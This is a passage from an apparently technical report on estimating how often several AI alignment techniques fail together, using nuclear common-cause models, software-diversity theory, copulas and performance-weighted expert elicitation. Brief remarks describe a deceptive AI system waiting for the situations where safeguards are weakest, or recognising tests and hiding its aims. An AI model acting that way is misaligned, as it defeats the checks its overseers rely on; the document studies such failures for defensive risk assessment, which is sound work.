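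The simplest is the beta-factor model. It divides each component's failures into a fraction β, which strike every component in the group at once, and the rest, which occur independently. If each of n techniques fails with probability Q, then approximately:

P(all n fail) ≈ βQ + [(1 − β)Q]ⁿ

With Q = 0.2 and β = 0.25, the shared part is 0.05. For two techniques, the independent part adds 0.15² = 0.0225, for a total of about 0.073. For three, it adds only 0.0034, for a total of about 0.053. The formula is a rare-event approximation that adds the two parts and ignores the small chance that both happen. The exact figure for two techniques is about 0.074.

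A fourth technique lowers the total to 0.0505, and adding more can't bring it below 0.05. Reducing β lowers the total much more. Two techniques with β = 0.1 have a joint failure probability of about 0.052, slightly lower than that of three techniques with β = 0.25. This supports Dung and Mai's advice to favour techniques that fail in different situations from most others.

The model's main simplification is that a shared cause always defeats the whole group. *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies*, a 1989 report prepared for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, lists several alternatives with more parameters. In the binomial failure rate model, a shock hits the group and each component then fails with some probability. The multiple Greek letter model adds a parameter for the chance that a failure shared by two components spreads to a third, another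 for a fourth, and so on.

The alpha-factor model, now among the most widely used, starts from event counts, with αₖ as the fraction of failure events that involve exactly k components. Suppose that among three techniques, 70 per cent of failure events involve one technique, 20 per cent involve two and 10 per cent involve all three. If each technique still fails with probability 0.2, single events that defeat all three have a probability of about 0.043, and smaller events that happen to coincide add about 0.012, for a total of 0.055. Half of each technique's failures also involve another technique, so a beta-factor analyst would set β at 0.5. The beta-factor model assumes that every shared failure defeats all three techniques, so the analyst would get 0.101.

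*A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) points out that separating the total failure rate from the alpha factors lets analysts estimate the two from different evidence. This is useful because analysts generally know a lot about how often a component fails and very little about how often components fail together. The same would be true of alignment techniques that researchers have tested one at a time.

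### Where nuclear analysts get β

A single plant has too few multiple failures to estimate β, so analysts pool events from many plants. According to the IAEA, they then reinterpret each event for the plant they are studying. Suppose a pump failed because a maintenance crew left its control cabinet unsealed and a steam leak made the room humid. Several pumps would fail this way only if the crew had left several cabinets unsealed and the steam could reach them all. The analyst has to judge whether that could happen given the studied plant's layout and maintenance routines.

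Idaho National Laboratory maintains a database of common-cause events for the NRC. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a refinement that gives each group of causes its own alpha factors. The nuclear industry had objected that, when one component failed from a known cause, the NRC's analysts estimated the danger to the others by averaging over every possible cause. For one type of motor-driven pump failure, the alpha factor for two pumps failing together is about 1.1 per cent over all causes, but 3.5 per cent when the cause is environmental.

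Even these data are becoming sparse. Ma and colleagues count 164 common-cause events for 1997–2001, but only 13 for 2017–2020. The decline is good for reactor safety but makes the parameters harder to estimate.

When data are missing, some analysts score a system's defences. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) uses this approach for digital control systems in nuclear plants, where records of software failing together are scarce. An assessor grades the system on eight factors, adds the points and divides by 51,000 to get β. The worst grade on every factor gives a β of 0.3, and the best gives 0.001. This is more structured than a guess, but the points come from an older scheme by an engineer named Humphreys, and nobody has derived a similar set for alignment.

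The value of β also depends on how different the components are. The IAEA suggests 0.1 as a presumably conservative value for a first screening of similar components. For plant-wide causes, *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) uses values from 0.0002 to 0.02. With Q = 0.2, even a β of 0.02 gives a 0.042 probability that two techniques both fail, close to the 0.04 expected if they were independent. But if each technique failed only once in a thousand cases, the same β would make joint failure about 21 times as likely as under independence.

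The 0.25 in the running example is therefore high by nuclear standards, but it may still be too low for alignment techniques that act on the same neural network. An organiser could ask experts for β directly: "Out of 100 occasions on which A fails, on how many would the same cause defeat every other technique in the stack?"

### Uncertainty about a shared failure rate

Techniques can be dependent even if no single event disables them together. Suppose an analyst believes that A and B fail independently, each with the same probability p, but does not know p. The analyst thinks p is 0.1 if alignment is easy and 0.5 if it is hard, and gives the hard case a probability of 0.25, so the average of p is 0.2. The joint failure probability is 0.75 × 0.1² + 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.07, rather than 0.2² = 0.04, because the failure of A is evidence that alignment is hard.

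In general, if E stands for the average over the analyst's beliefs and Var for their variance:

P(A and B fail) = E[p²] = E[p]² + Var(p)

A variance is never negative, so uncertainty about a shared rate can only raise the joint probability. Analysts often describe beliefs about an unknown probability with a beta distribution, which is unrelated to the beta-factor model. Beta(1,4) has a mean of 0.2 and puts about three-quarters of its weight between 0.05 and 0.5. This is close to the earlier expert's answer about technique A, a best guess of 0.2 with 80 per cent confidence in that range. Its variance is about 0.027, so the joint failure probability is 0.04 + 0.027, or 0.067. Updating gives the same figure. Once A has failed, the average of p rises from 1/5 to 1/3, and 0.2 × 1/3 is 0.067.

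The effect grows quickly with the number of techniques. For ten techniques that share the unknown rate, Beta(1,4) gives a joint failure probability of about one in a thousand, whereas multiplying ten failure probabilities of 0.2 gives about one in ten million.

An analyst who multiplies only the experts' best guesses discards the variance in their ranges. Running a simulation does not help if the program draws each technique's failure rate independently, because that treats the doubts about A as unrelated to the doubts about B. Multiplying the averages is correct when the doubts are in fact unrelated. For example, an expert may be unsure about A because they don't know how careless human raters are, and unsure about B because they don't know how well researchers can read a network's internal activity. To find out whether an expert's doubts are related, an organiser can ask, "If you learned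 that A's true failure rate was 0.4, would you change your estimate for B?"

### Hard inputs and deliberate diversity

The same identity appears in software engineering, where p varies from one input to another instead of being unknown. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, a technical memorandum for NASA, imagined drawing programs at random from all those that programmers might write for a given task. They defined θ(x) as the share of these programs that fail on input x. Two programs drawn independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so for a random input the probability that both fail is:

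E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

Separately written programs tend to fail on the same hard inputs. Their failures are independent overall only if every input is equally hard, which almost never happens. A low average failure rate does not make the failures independent, because the dependence comes from variation in difficulty between inputs.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) show how large the effect can be with a small invented example in *Modelling software design diversity*. The software faces five possible inputs, one of which arises 99 per cent of the time and never causes a failure. Most failures come from two rare inputs, on which 60 and 70 per cent of the programs fail. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058, and two fail together with probability 0.0037, so when one fails, the other also fails nearly two-thirds of the time. If failures were independent, the joint probability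 would be about 0.00003, roughly a hundred times lower.

Eckhardt and Lee also calculated how many versions a designer would need to get a system's failure probability below one in a billion if the system follows the majority of its versions. Assuming a plausible spread of difficulty and an average failure probability of 0.0002 per version, they found that the designer would need seventeen versions, compared with five if versions failed independently. If more than half of all possible programs fail on some input, adding versions makes the majority more likely to be wrong on that input. A developer would face this problem if an AI system's action is blocked only when most of its monitors object, but not if a single objection is enough.

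Littlewood and Miller (1989) generalised the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*. They let the teams use deliberately different methods, such as different programming languages or testing procedures, so that each method has its own pattern of difficulty:

P(A and B fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs and negative if one does well where the other does badly. Suppose half of all situations are unfamiliar, and A fails in 35 per cent of those and 5 per cent of the familiar ones, for an average of 20 per cent. The joint failure probability is 0.0625 if B has the same pattern and 0.0175 if B has the reverse pattern, whereas independence would give 0.04.

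This is the strongest theoretical argument for choosing alignment techniques that work in different ways. Littlewood and colleagues think some difference between methods is always likely to help if the methods are equally reliable, but they see no current way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found one in experimental data, but only in a rather contrived case, and they needed dozens of programs to detect it. Reliability also matters, because adding a very different but much worse method can be less useful than applying the better method twice.

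Airbus used diverse software in its A320, A330 and A340 families, although it did not rely on that diversity to certify the aircraft. Boeing decided against diverse software for the 777 because keeping the teams apart would have restricted the communication between software and system engineers that helps catch mistakes in the requirements. AI developers would face a similar choice if they asked separate teams to develop separate safeguards.

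Testing can also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions more alike in how they fail. If a developer improves A and B against the same collection of attacks, both will get better at stopping those attacks, but the remaining failures may be those that the collection didn't cover and the developer didn't anticipate.

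The quantities in these models are even harder to measure than β. To estimate θ for one input, an analyst would need to run many independently developed programs on it, and no one will develop RLHF independently that many times. Experts can only estimate roughly how θ varies across inputs, by dividing situations into a few classes and judging how likely each technique is to fail in each class.

### Copulas for causes that nobody can name

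When experts believe that two techniques are related but cannot say why, an analyst can still include the relationship by using a copula. Sklar's theorem, which Iskandar uses to bring dependence into risk models, guarantees that an analyst can split any joint distribution into its marginal distributions and a copula that connects them.

The Gaussian, or normal, copula gives each technique a hidden score for how badly it performs, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For A and B, the calculation runs as follows:

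1. Set the threshold for failure. A fails with probability 0.2, and 20 per cent of scores lie above 0.84, so A fails when its score exceeds 0.84. The same threshold applies to B.
2. Choose the correlation between the two scores, for example 0.5.
3. Calculate the probability that both scores exceed 0.84. Statistical software gives 0.087.

B therefore fails in about 44 per cent of the cases where A does. If C's score also has a correlation of 0.5 with A's and B's, all three fail with probability 0.050. The calculation is equivalent to assuming that an unidentified shared cause accounts for half the variance of every score.

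With seven techniques, a Gaussian copula needs 21 correlations, and experts may supply a set that no real variables could have, as happened in Clemen and Reilly's airline model. A vine copula avoids this problem by building the joint distribution from pairs. The analyst specifies one copula for A and B, another for B and C, and a third for the relationship that remains between A and C once B's score is known. If the A–B and B–C correlations are both 0.5 and no relationship remains between A and C, the overall correlation between A and C is 0.25. The experts can set the remaining correlation anywhere between −1 and 1 without contradicting their other answers. They can also choose a different kind of copula for each pair. But the questions get harder with more techniques. For seven techniques, 15 of the 21 relationships are conditional on at least one other technique, and one is conditional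 on five.

The choice of copula has its greatest effect on rare failures, as the earlier comparison of the Clayton and Gumbel copulas showed. The reason is how each copula behaves at the extremes. The table gives the chance that B fails when A has failed, for Gaussian and Gumbel copulas with the same overall strength of dependence (a Kendall's tau of 1/3):

| Each technique's failure probability | Gaussian copula | Gumbel copula |
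|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 44% | 51% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 42% |
| 0.001 | 5% | 41% |

The techniques become nearly independent as failures get rarer under the Gaussian copula, but under the Gumbel copula the chance that B fails too never drops below 41 per cent. The analyst cannot determine which column is right from an expert's answer about ordinary performance. If experts think that the worst situations would defeat every technique, the Gaussian copula is a poor choice, even if it is convenient.

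Analysts can also turn the earlier formula for correlated yes/no events into a copula. Miralles-Dolz, Gray and colleagues (2023), in *Correlation-Based And-Operations Can Be Copulas*, prove that this works if the analyst replaces any impossible result with the nearest possible one. For techniques D and E, which fail with probabilities 0.1 and 0.4, a stated correlation of 0.5 gives a joint probability of 0.113, which the analyst would cut to 0.1. This lets the calculation continue, but it turns an expert's mistake into a claim that E fails every time D does, so it would be safer to ask the expert again.

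### How much the choice of model matters

Models that give the same failure probabilities for single techniques and pairs can give very different ones for larger stacks. In the next table, every technique fails with probability 0.2. In all the models except independence, any two techniques fail together with probability 0.067. This requires a β of about 0.21 in the beta-factor model and a correlation of about 0.31 in the Gaussian copula.

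| Model | Two fail | Three fail | Ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.040 | 0.008 | 0.0000001 |
| Shared unknown rate, Beta(1,4) | 0.067 | 0.029 | 0.0010 |
| Gaussian copula | 0.067 | 0.029 | 0.0013 |
| Beta-factor | 0.067 | 0.046 | 0.042 |

For ten techniques, the beta-factor model gives a joint failure probability about forty times higher than the shared unknown rate model does. The beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause defeats every technique, including any the developer adds later, whereas the other two dependent models assume that a bad situation only makes each failure more likely. Experts who have answered questions about pairs of techniques have not said which assumption they believe. The organisers need to ask them separately whether anything would defeat the entire stack, and how probable it is.

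Nuclear analysts have less reason to worry about which common-cause model they choose. The IAEA cites two benchmark exercises from the 1980s, one European and one Scandinavian, which found that the choice was unimportant if analysts used a consistent set of data. With records of triple and quadruple failures to fit, the models give similar results. Without such records, the choice of model is itself a judgement about alignment, and the analyst should ask the experts about it.

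### Where the models break

Any of these models can leave out a cause. In the version of the Bayesian network where a capability jump makes deception more likely, an analyst who forgot about jumps could still have the correct marginal probability of failure for every technique, but would put the probability that all three fail at 0.019, half the correct 0.038.

One remedy is to add an unnamed cause that defeats every technique. If experts give it a probability of 0.01, the original network's probability that all three techniques fail rises from 0.021 to 0.031, while each technique's marginal probability of failure rises only from 0.2 to 0.208. Experts are likely to set this number too low, because people allow too little for causes missing from a list. Overcounting is also a risk, and the IAEA warns analysts to track which mechanisms they have modelled explicitly so that they don't count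 them again in the common-cause term.

The models weight each situation by how often it arises, but an attacker can search for the situations in which the safeguards are weakest, and a deceptive AI system could wait for one. In the software example from Littlewood and colleagues, two programs fail together 0.37 per cent of the time, and the hardest input arises in only 0.45 per cent of cases. Someone who could submit that input at will would defeat both programs 49 per cent of the time. The relevant figure against such an opponent is the joint failure probability in the worst situation the opponent can reach.

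Diversity helps even more against an attacker than against chance. In the example of familiar and unfamiliar situations, an attacker who always chooses the unfamiliar ones defeats both A and B with probability 0.1225 if the same situations are difficult for both. If the situations that are difficult for one are easy for the other, the attacker gains nothing by choosing, and the probability stays at 0.0175.

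Finally, techniques can alter one another, as in the earlier example of training that changes the internal patterns representation engineering is used to detect. The Bayesian network left out such effects because it had no arrow from A to B. If one of them raised B's failure rate from 60 to 90 per cent in cases where A fails on a deceptive system, the joint failure probability of A and B would rise from 0.08 to 0.116. An analyst can represent this by adding an arrow from A to B and asking the experts two more questions. If the developer alternates between the techniques, so that each changes the conditions for the other, a single diagram is not enough, because a Bayesian network cannot contain a loop. The analyst has to draw a new copy of the variables for every round of training, and the experts have to say how each round affects the next.

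## Weighting experts by their answers to test questions

All of these models take their probabilities from experts, who often disagree. If three specialists put technique A's chance of failing at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.45, a plain average gives 0.2, but the analyst may have reason to trust some of them more than others. Reputation is a poor guide to whose estimates to trust. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, describe a review of six expert panels in which the ratings experts received from one another matched their experience and publication records, but not how well they judged unknown quantities.

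Performance weighting gives more influence to experts who do well on test questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The best-known version is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Analysts have since used it with more than a hundred panels, on subjects such as volcanic eruptions, melting ice sheets and food poisoning.

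### The two scores

Each expert answers every question with a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. Suppose a question asks what percentage of harmful requests a new AI model will answer in an upcoming safety test, and an expert says 2, 6 and 20. The expert is giving a 5 per cent chance that the true figure is 2 or lower, a 45 per cent chance that it is between 2 and 6, a 45 per cent chance that it is between 6 and 20, and a 5 per cent chance that it is above 20.

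A single answer reveals little, but over many questions the true values should fall into the four intervals in roughly those proportions. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the mismatch with this statistic:

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ ÷ pᵢ), summed over the four intervals

N is the number of test questions, sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in interval i, and pᵢ is the share that should have (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 or 0.05). The statistic is 0 when the two sets of shares match and grows as they diverge. If the expert's percentiles are right and the questions are independent, it approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The accuracy score is the probability that a variable with this distribution would be at least as large as the statistic. A score near 0 means that an expert with correct percentiles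 would very rarely get a match this poor.

An expert could earn a high accuracy score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model adds an information score. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10 per cent at each end. For a percentage, the range can simply be 0 to 100. If rᵢ is the fraction of this range that interval i covers, then:

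information = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ ÷ rᵢ)

This score measures how concentrated an expert's distribution is, regardless of whether the expert was right, and the analyst averages it over the questions. An expert who spreads probability evenly over the whole range scores 0. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, give examples for a question whose answer is a percentage. Answers of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and the narrower 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. But 15, 17 and 75 also score about 1.15, despite their wider range, because the expert has put 45 per cent of the probability between 15 and 17.

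An expert's weight is proportional to the product of their accuracy and information scores, or 0 if the accuracy score is below a cutoff. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability distributions. In practice, accuracy affects the weights far more than information does. Colson and Cooke report that information scores typically differ by a factor of about three within a panel, whereas accuracy scores differ by several orders of magnitude. An expert therefore cannot make up for poor accuracy by giving narrow ranges.

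### An example with ten test questions

Three hypothetical experts, Ruth, Lena and Omar, answer ten test questions. The information scores are assumed.

| | Ruth | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four intervals | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 1, 6, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Mismatch statistic | 0.89 | 2.98 | 15.01 |
| Accuracy score | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.002 |
| Information score | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Weight with no cutoff | 58.1% | 41.5% | 0.3% |

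Ruth's statistic is 20 × (2 × 0.1 × ln 2 + 2 × 0.4 × ln(0.4 ÷ 0.45)), which is 0.89. Her accuracy score of 0.83 is the highest possible with ten questions, because a score of 1 would require exactly 0.5 or 4.5 true values in each interval. An expert needs at least 20 questions to score 1. Omar gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside them, when he should have expected one.

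Suppose failure again means letting through more than a stated share of harmful requests, and the experts' distributions for technique A imply failure probabilities of 0.05 for Ruth, 0.1 for Lena and 0.45 for Omar. Equal weights give 0.2, and performance weights give about 0.07. Nearly all of the drop comes from setting Omar's answer aside.

To choose the cutoff, the analyst tries each expert's accuracy score in turn, pooling the experts who score at least that high. The analyst then works out the pool's percentiles for the test questions, scores the pool as if it were another expert, and picks the cutoff whose pool has the highest product of accuracy and information. Here, a cutoff between 0.002 and 0.39 would remove only Omar, and one between 0.39 and 0.83 would leave Ruth alone. Colson and Cooke found that a single expert also received all the weight in 15 of 33 studies, under the version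 of the model that gives each expert the same weight on every question.

Cooke shows that with the cutoff, experts maximise their long-run expected score only by stating what they really believe. Some organisers dislike the cutoff because it can give colleagues a weight of zero. An analyst could instead search directly for the weights that give the pool its best score, but Cooke advises against this because such weights generally don't reflect how well each expert did, and experts might tilt their answers to get the result they want.

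Ten questions are enough to identify Omar as overconfident, but not to rank Ruth above Lena. Hanea and Nane describe two experts with the same accuracy scores as Ruth and Lena, 0.83 and 0.39. The two experts' answers differed only in four medians, which the lower-scoring expert got exactly right. A true value equal to the median counts as falling below it, so the true values were spread less evenly across that expert's intervals. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between scores above 0.05, partly because the chi-square approximation is poor with only ten questions. But if Ruth and Lena had the same information score, Ruth would still get about twice Lena's weight.

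### Evidence from past panels

Many experts do badly on test questions, which is the strongest argument for testing them. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) collected 49 studies completed since 2006, with 516 experts. Only 133, about a quarter, had accuracy scores above 0.05, though most panels included one or two experts who scored above that level.

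Colson and Cooke describe, for example, a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. Nine experts answered 13 test questions about matters such as fish catches and spending on sport fishing, and US agencies later published the true figures. The experts' accuracy scores ranged from below one in a hundred million to 0.45, and the model gave all the weight to two of them. The resulting pool had an accuracy score of 0.93, compared with 0.04 for a pool with equal weights. The two pools had similar medians for the target questions, but the equally weighted pool's ranges were on average 34 per cent wider.

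That comparison is biased toward the model, because the analysts used the same 13 questions to choose the weights and to score the pool. Ideally, they would compare the pools on the target questions, but the target quantities were later observed in only two of the 45 applications up to 2006. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the test questions and score the pools on the others.

Robert Clemen was the first to test performance weights on questions that had not been used to set them, in 2008. He removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the new pool on the missing question. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, but chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in five. Lin and Cheng repeated the test and found a significant advantage for performance weights among 28 studies, but no significant advantage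 when they extended the set to 40.

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads 80 per cent of the time, another says 20 per cent, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts have done equally well, so the pooled probability of heads is 50 per cent. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the pool gives the removed tail a probability of only 0.32. Likewise, it gives any removed head a probability of 0.32. The example uses a simpler weighting rule than the classical model's, but the bias is real. It should be worst when the experts are about equally good, because a single question can then swing the weights, and this is also when weighting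 can help least.

In 2014, Eggstaff and colleagues split each study's questions into training and test sets in every possible way. Colson and Cooke argued that very small training sets give erratic weights, so they trained on 80 per cent of the questions. With ten questions, there are 45 ways to train on eight and test on two.

| Comparison | Studies | Questions used to set the weights | Performance weights better in | Average ratio of scores |
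|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clemen, 2008 | 14 | All but one | 9 | – |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, 2014 | 62 | Every possible subset | 45 | 2.25 |
| Colson and Cooke, 2017 | 33 | 80% | 26 | 1.44 |
| Cooke and colleagues, 2019 | 49 | 80% | 42 | 1.63 |

The last column is the performance-weighted pool's score (accuracy times information) divided by the equally weighted pool's score. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 26 or more wins in 33 studies would be about one in a thousand, and the chance of 42 or more in 49 would be about two in ten million. However, the rows overlap, because the 49 studies include the 33, and some of those were also in the 2014 analysis.

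Performance weighting helps much less on new questions. In the 33 studies, performance-weighted pools scored 3.36 times as high as equally weighted pools on the questions used to set the weights, but only 1.44 times as high on the others. The ratio ranged from 0.44 in a study of surgical procedures to about 7.5 in one of flight crew errors. The gains were larger when the panel included at least one accurate expert.

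The whole advantage of performance weights comes from information, meaning that the pooled ranges are tighter. The percentiles of performance-weighted pools matched the true values slightly less well, with an average accuracy score on new questions of 0.43 in the 49 studies, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. This difference is small for this score, but it matters for safety because a developer deciding whether to deploy a system may care more about whether the range includes the bad outcomes than about how narrow it is.

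Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in skill or only in luck. In each of 49 studies, they shuffled answers at random among the panel's members 1,000 times to create artificial experts with no lasting skill. If real experts differed only in luck, their panel's average accuracy should exceed 95 per cent of the shuffled averages in two or three studies. It did so in 20. Cooke and colleagues conclude that this also undermines equal weighting, but that goes too far, because experts can differ in skill even when ten questions are too few to measure it well enough to improve on a plain average.

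Weights based on test questions can depend heavily on which questions are used. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 16 test questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each possible set of 13. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to all of the weight, depending on which three questions were left out. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods*, a World Health Organization study, says that most applications use 8 to 15 test questions and that adding more does not significantly change the weights. The ice-sheet results make this hard to accept as a general rule. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 test questions for a workshop lasting a day or more.

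Independent replication would also help, because Cooke co-wrote the last two comparisons in the table and Mazzuchi also worked on the 2014 one. *What is a Good Calibration Question?* (Hemming, Hanea and Burgman, 2021) found a similar pattern, in which performance weights did better on the combined score but not on accuracy.

*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) finds that experts' single best guesses sometimes miss so badly that their average does not settle on a stable answer, and adding more experts makes it worse. When experts give probability distributions instead, larger and more diverse panels make the pool more accurate, and performance weights improve it further. In the 2019 data, the average of the experts' medians missed the truth by about 1.6 times as much as the median of the performance-weighted pool, and by about 1.3 times as much as the median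 of an equally weighted pool. This suggests that an organiser who cannot find good test questions can still get a good part of the benefit by asking for distributions and weighting them equally.

### Probabilities of yes/no events

These results come from estimates of continuous quantities, such as a weight of fish or a rise in sea level. Alignment estimates usually concern the probabilities of events, and *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* points out that none of the evidence it reviews for performance weights concerns such probabilities.

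Cooke's theory can handle events. The analyst groups the events to which an expert gave the same probability and compares that probability with the share that happened. Experts also get a higher information score for giving probabilities close to 0 or 1. But according to Hanea and Nane, analysts have rarely used this version, the standard software does not include it, and it needs many more test questions. They also advise against mixing events and continuous quantities in one exercise.

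Testing experts on the probabilities of events takes more questions than testing them on percentiles. Suppose an expert gives a probability of 0.2 to each of ten independent events whose true probability is 0.4. The organisers mark an expert down only for a result that an accurate expert would get less than 5 per cent of the time, which here means five or more events happening. They would catch this expert only 37 per cent of the time. With 50 events, the threshold is 16 and they would catch the expert about 90 per cent of the time. Those 50 events test only the expert's use of 0.2, so other probabilities need events of their own. With percentiles, every question tests the same four probabilities, so all the answers count towards one score.

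Experts' estimates of small probabilities are even harder to check, for the same reason that safety tests seldom reveal rare joint failures. With any feasible number of test events, an expert could be wrong by a factor of ten and still look accurate.

Forecasting tournaments can include enough questions to score people on the probabilities they give to events. The Good Judgment Project started with more than 3,000 volunteers forecasting world affairs and selected a small group of "superforecasters" by their results. Colson and Cooke liken this selection to giving 98 per cent of the participants a weight of zero. Hanea and Nane's *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions* uses a large set of geopolitical forecasts to compare a new way of scoring event probabilities with established ones. A panel of eight alignment specialists meeting for two days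 could not produce that much data.

The organisers can avoid much of the problem by asking experts to estimate shares instead of the probabilities of events. Suppose technique A counts as failed if it lets through more than 12 per cent of harmful requests, and an expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for that share are 1, 4 and 16 per cent. The classical model spreads probability evenly between percentiles, so the interval from 12 to 16 per cent holds a third of the 0.45 between 4 and 16, or 0.15. Adding the 0.05 above 16 per cent gives a failure probability of 0.2. The organisers can then score the expert on percentile questions in the same form. Like concordance questions, this works only for failures that vary by degree.

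### Test questions for alignment experts

Hanea and Nane prefer test questions on the same subject as the target questions, with answers that will first become known soon after the elicitation. Their second choice is either existing but unpublished results on that subject or future results from a neighbouring one. Existing results from a neighbouring subject are the last resort. General knowledge questions, such as asking alignment researchers when a company was founded, are no use. Colson and Cooke report that experts answer such questions no better than other people, and that the answers don't predict performance in the expert's own field.

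Alignment has one advantage over volcanology here, because new results appear all the time. Organisers could ask for 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for questions like these:

- In a developer's next published safety evaluation, what percentage of a fixed set of harmful requests will a model trained with RLHF answer?
- In a red-team exercise, where hired testers attack a system, how many hours will pass before someone gets round a particular safeguard?
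- When another laboratory repeats the experiment in which training on insecure code caused wider misbehaviour, what percentage of the new model's answers will be misaligned?
- In a forthcoming debate experiment, what percentage of questions will human judges decide correctly?
- If researchers strengthen a pattern of activity associated with honesty in a model they have not tried before, by what percentage will its false statements fall?

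Each question concerns one technique or one failure mode, so the set needs to cover every technique in the stack. Hanea and Nane suggest separate panels with their own test questions when disciplines differ greatly, but this would be difficult with so few experts.

A bigger problem is that the accuracy score treats the questions as independent, when ten questions about the same new model are not. If the model's developer has made an unexpected advance in safety training, an expert might overestimate all ten failure rates and get a terrible score because of one surprise. Spreading the questions over several developers, techniques and types of test would reduce this risk.

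The test questions also need answers that the experts don't already know. An employee of the developer may have seen the results, and their score would then reflect their access rather than their judgement. The organisers need one or two specialists to help write the questions, and those specialists cannot then take part as scored experts. Fifteen questions would require each expert to provide 45 more figures.

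### Whether skill carries over to catastrophic failures

These test questions are all about systems that exist now or will exist within months, while the target questions are about catastrophic failures of stronger systems. An expert might predict evaluation results very well by knowing how developers build their tests and how quickly refusal rates improve, but that knowledge could be useless for judging a system that recognises tests and hides its aims.

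A milder version of this problem occurs in other fields. Hanea and Nane describe a study of a parasite that had begun to infect a new species of oyster. There were no data on this combination, so the organisers asked about the same parasite in another oyster species and a related parasite in the same species. An alignment organiser can similarly ask about the same technique on a weaker system. But the biologists had good reasons to expect the infections to resemble one another, whereas a much stronger AI system might fail in ways that weaker ones cannot.

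Hemming and colleagues tested what happens when many of the test questions come from outside the subject of the target questions. Experts could not adapt their knowledge across very different fields, and a pool's results on the questions that set its weights did not accurately predict its performance on the irrelevant ones. They advise organisers who can't find relevant test questions to use equal weights and improve the judgements in other ways. More encouragingly for alignment, weights set with irrelevant questions performed about as well as weights set with relevant ones. Both kinds of question may measure some general ability to judge one's own uncertainty, or neither set of weights may have had much predictive value.

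Defenders of testing reply that an unscored panel has not demonstrated any skill. Its members have credentials, but so did the 383 of 516 experts whose accuracy scores were 0.05 or lower. A researcher whose 90 per cent ranges miss six results out of ten on current models has a serious problem with stating uncertainty, and it would be odd to assume that the problem disappears when the questions get harder. This is a convincing reason to ask test questions, but a weaker one for letting the scores determine the weights. If skill does not carry over to the target question, the model can base the whole estimate on one or two people for reasons unrelated to that question.

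Performance weighting can give a few experts most of the weight. In *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients*, nine participants answered 14 test questions and then estimated the probability that various frail patients would die within 30 days. Only two participants, both surgical residents, had accuracy scores above 0.05, and together they received 93 per cent of the weight. The performance-weighted estimate was lower than the equally weighted one for every patient, with a range across patients of 12 to 51 per cent instead of 21 to 63 per cent. The two residents may have been right. But if the members of an alignment panel who scored best on questions about current models were also more optimistic about future ones, performance weighting would lower the joint failure estimate, and the test questions could not show whether that change was justified.

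For alignment, it seems best to use the scores mainly to identify severe overconfidence. Organisers could give equal weight to every expert with an accuracy score above 0.05 and exclude the rest. They could also report the results with full performance weights and with no weights. In the example, this rule would exclude Omar and average Ruth's and Lena's answers, giving a failure probability of 0.075 for technique A, close to the model's 0.07. If the three versions led to different decisions about deployment, the developer would know that the decision depended on whether skill on the test questions carries over to alignment.

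Organisers can also collect some evidence on that question by scoring experts on one generation of models, asking similar questions about the next, more capable generation, and checking whether the same people do well again. If the rankings changed completely, there would be little reason to trust them for a system several generations away. If they stayed similar, the case for weighting would be stronger, though only for questions about single techniques. Hanea and Nane cite two studies in which experts who were better at judging single quantities tended to be worse at judging the dependence between them.

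## Scoring and combining judgments of dependence

An expert whose ranges for A and B are well calibrated may still not know how often the two fail together. The classical model scores each range separately, so the expert would get the same accuracy score whether they believed that A and B were independent or that they always failed together. To find out who can judge dependence, organisers have to ask about quantities whose dependence they already know.

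### Skill at single quantities and skill at dependence

Morales-Nápoles, Hanea and Worm (2014), in *Experimental results about the assessments of conditional rank correlations by experts*, did this in the air pollution test described earlier. The 14 participants, nine graduate students and five researchers, judged how sulphur dioxide from power plants in five areas relates to fine particles at one site in Alabama, once for the real relationships and once for an invented set. The organisers also used ten of the questions as test questions and scored the answers with the classical model.

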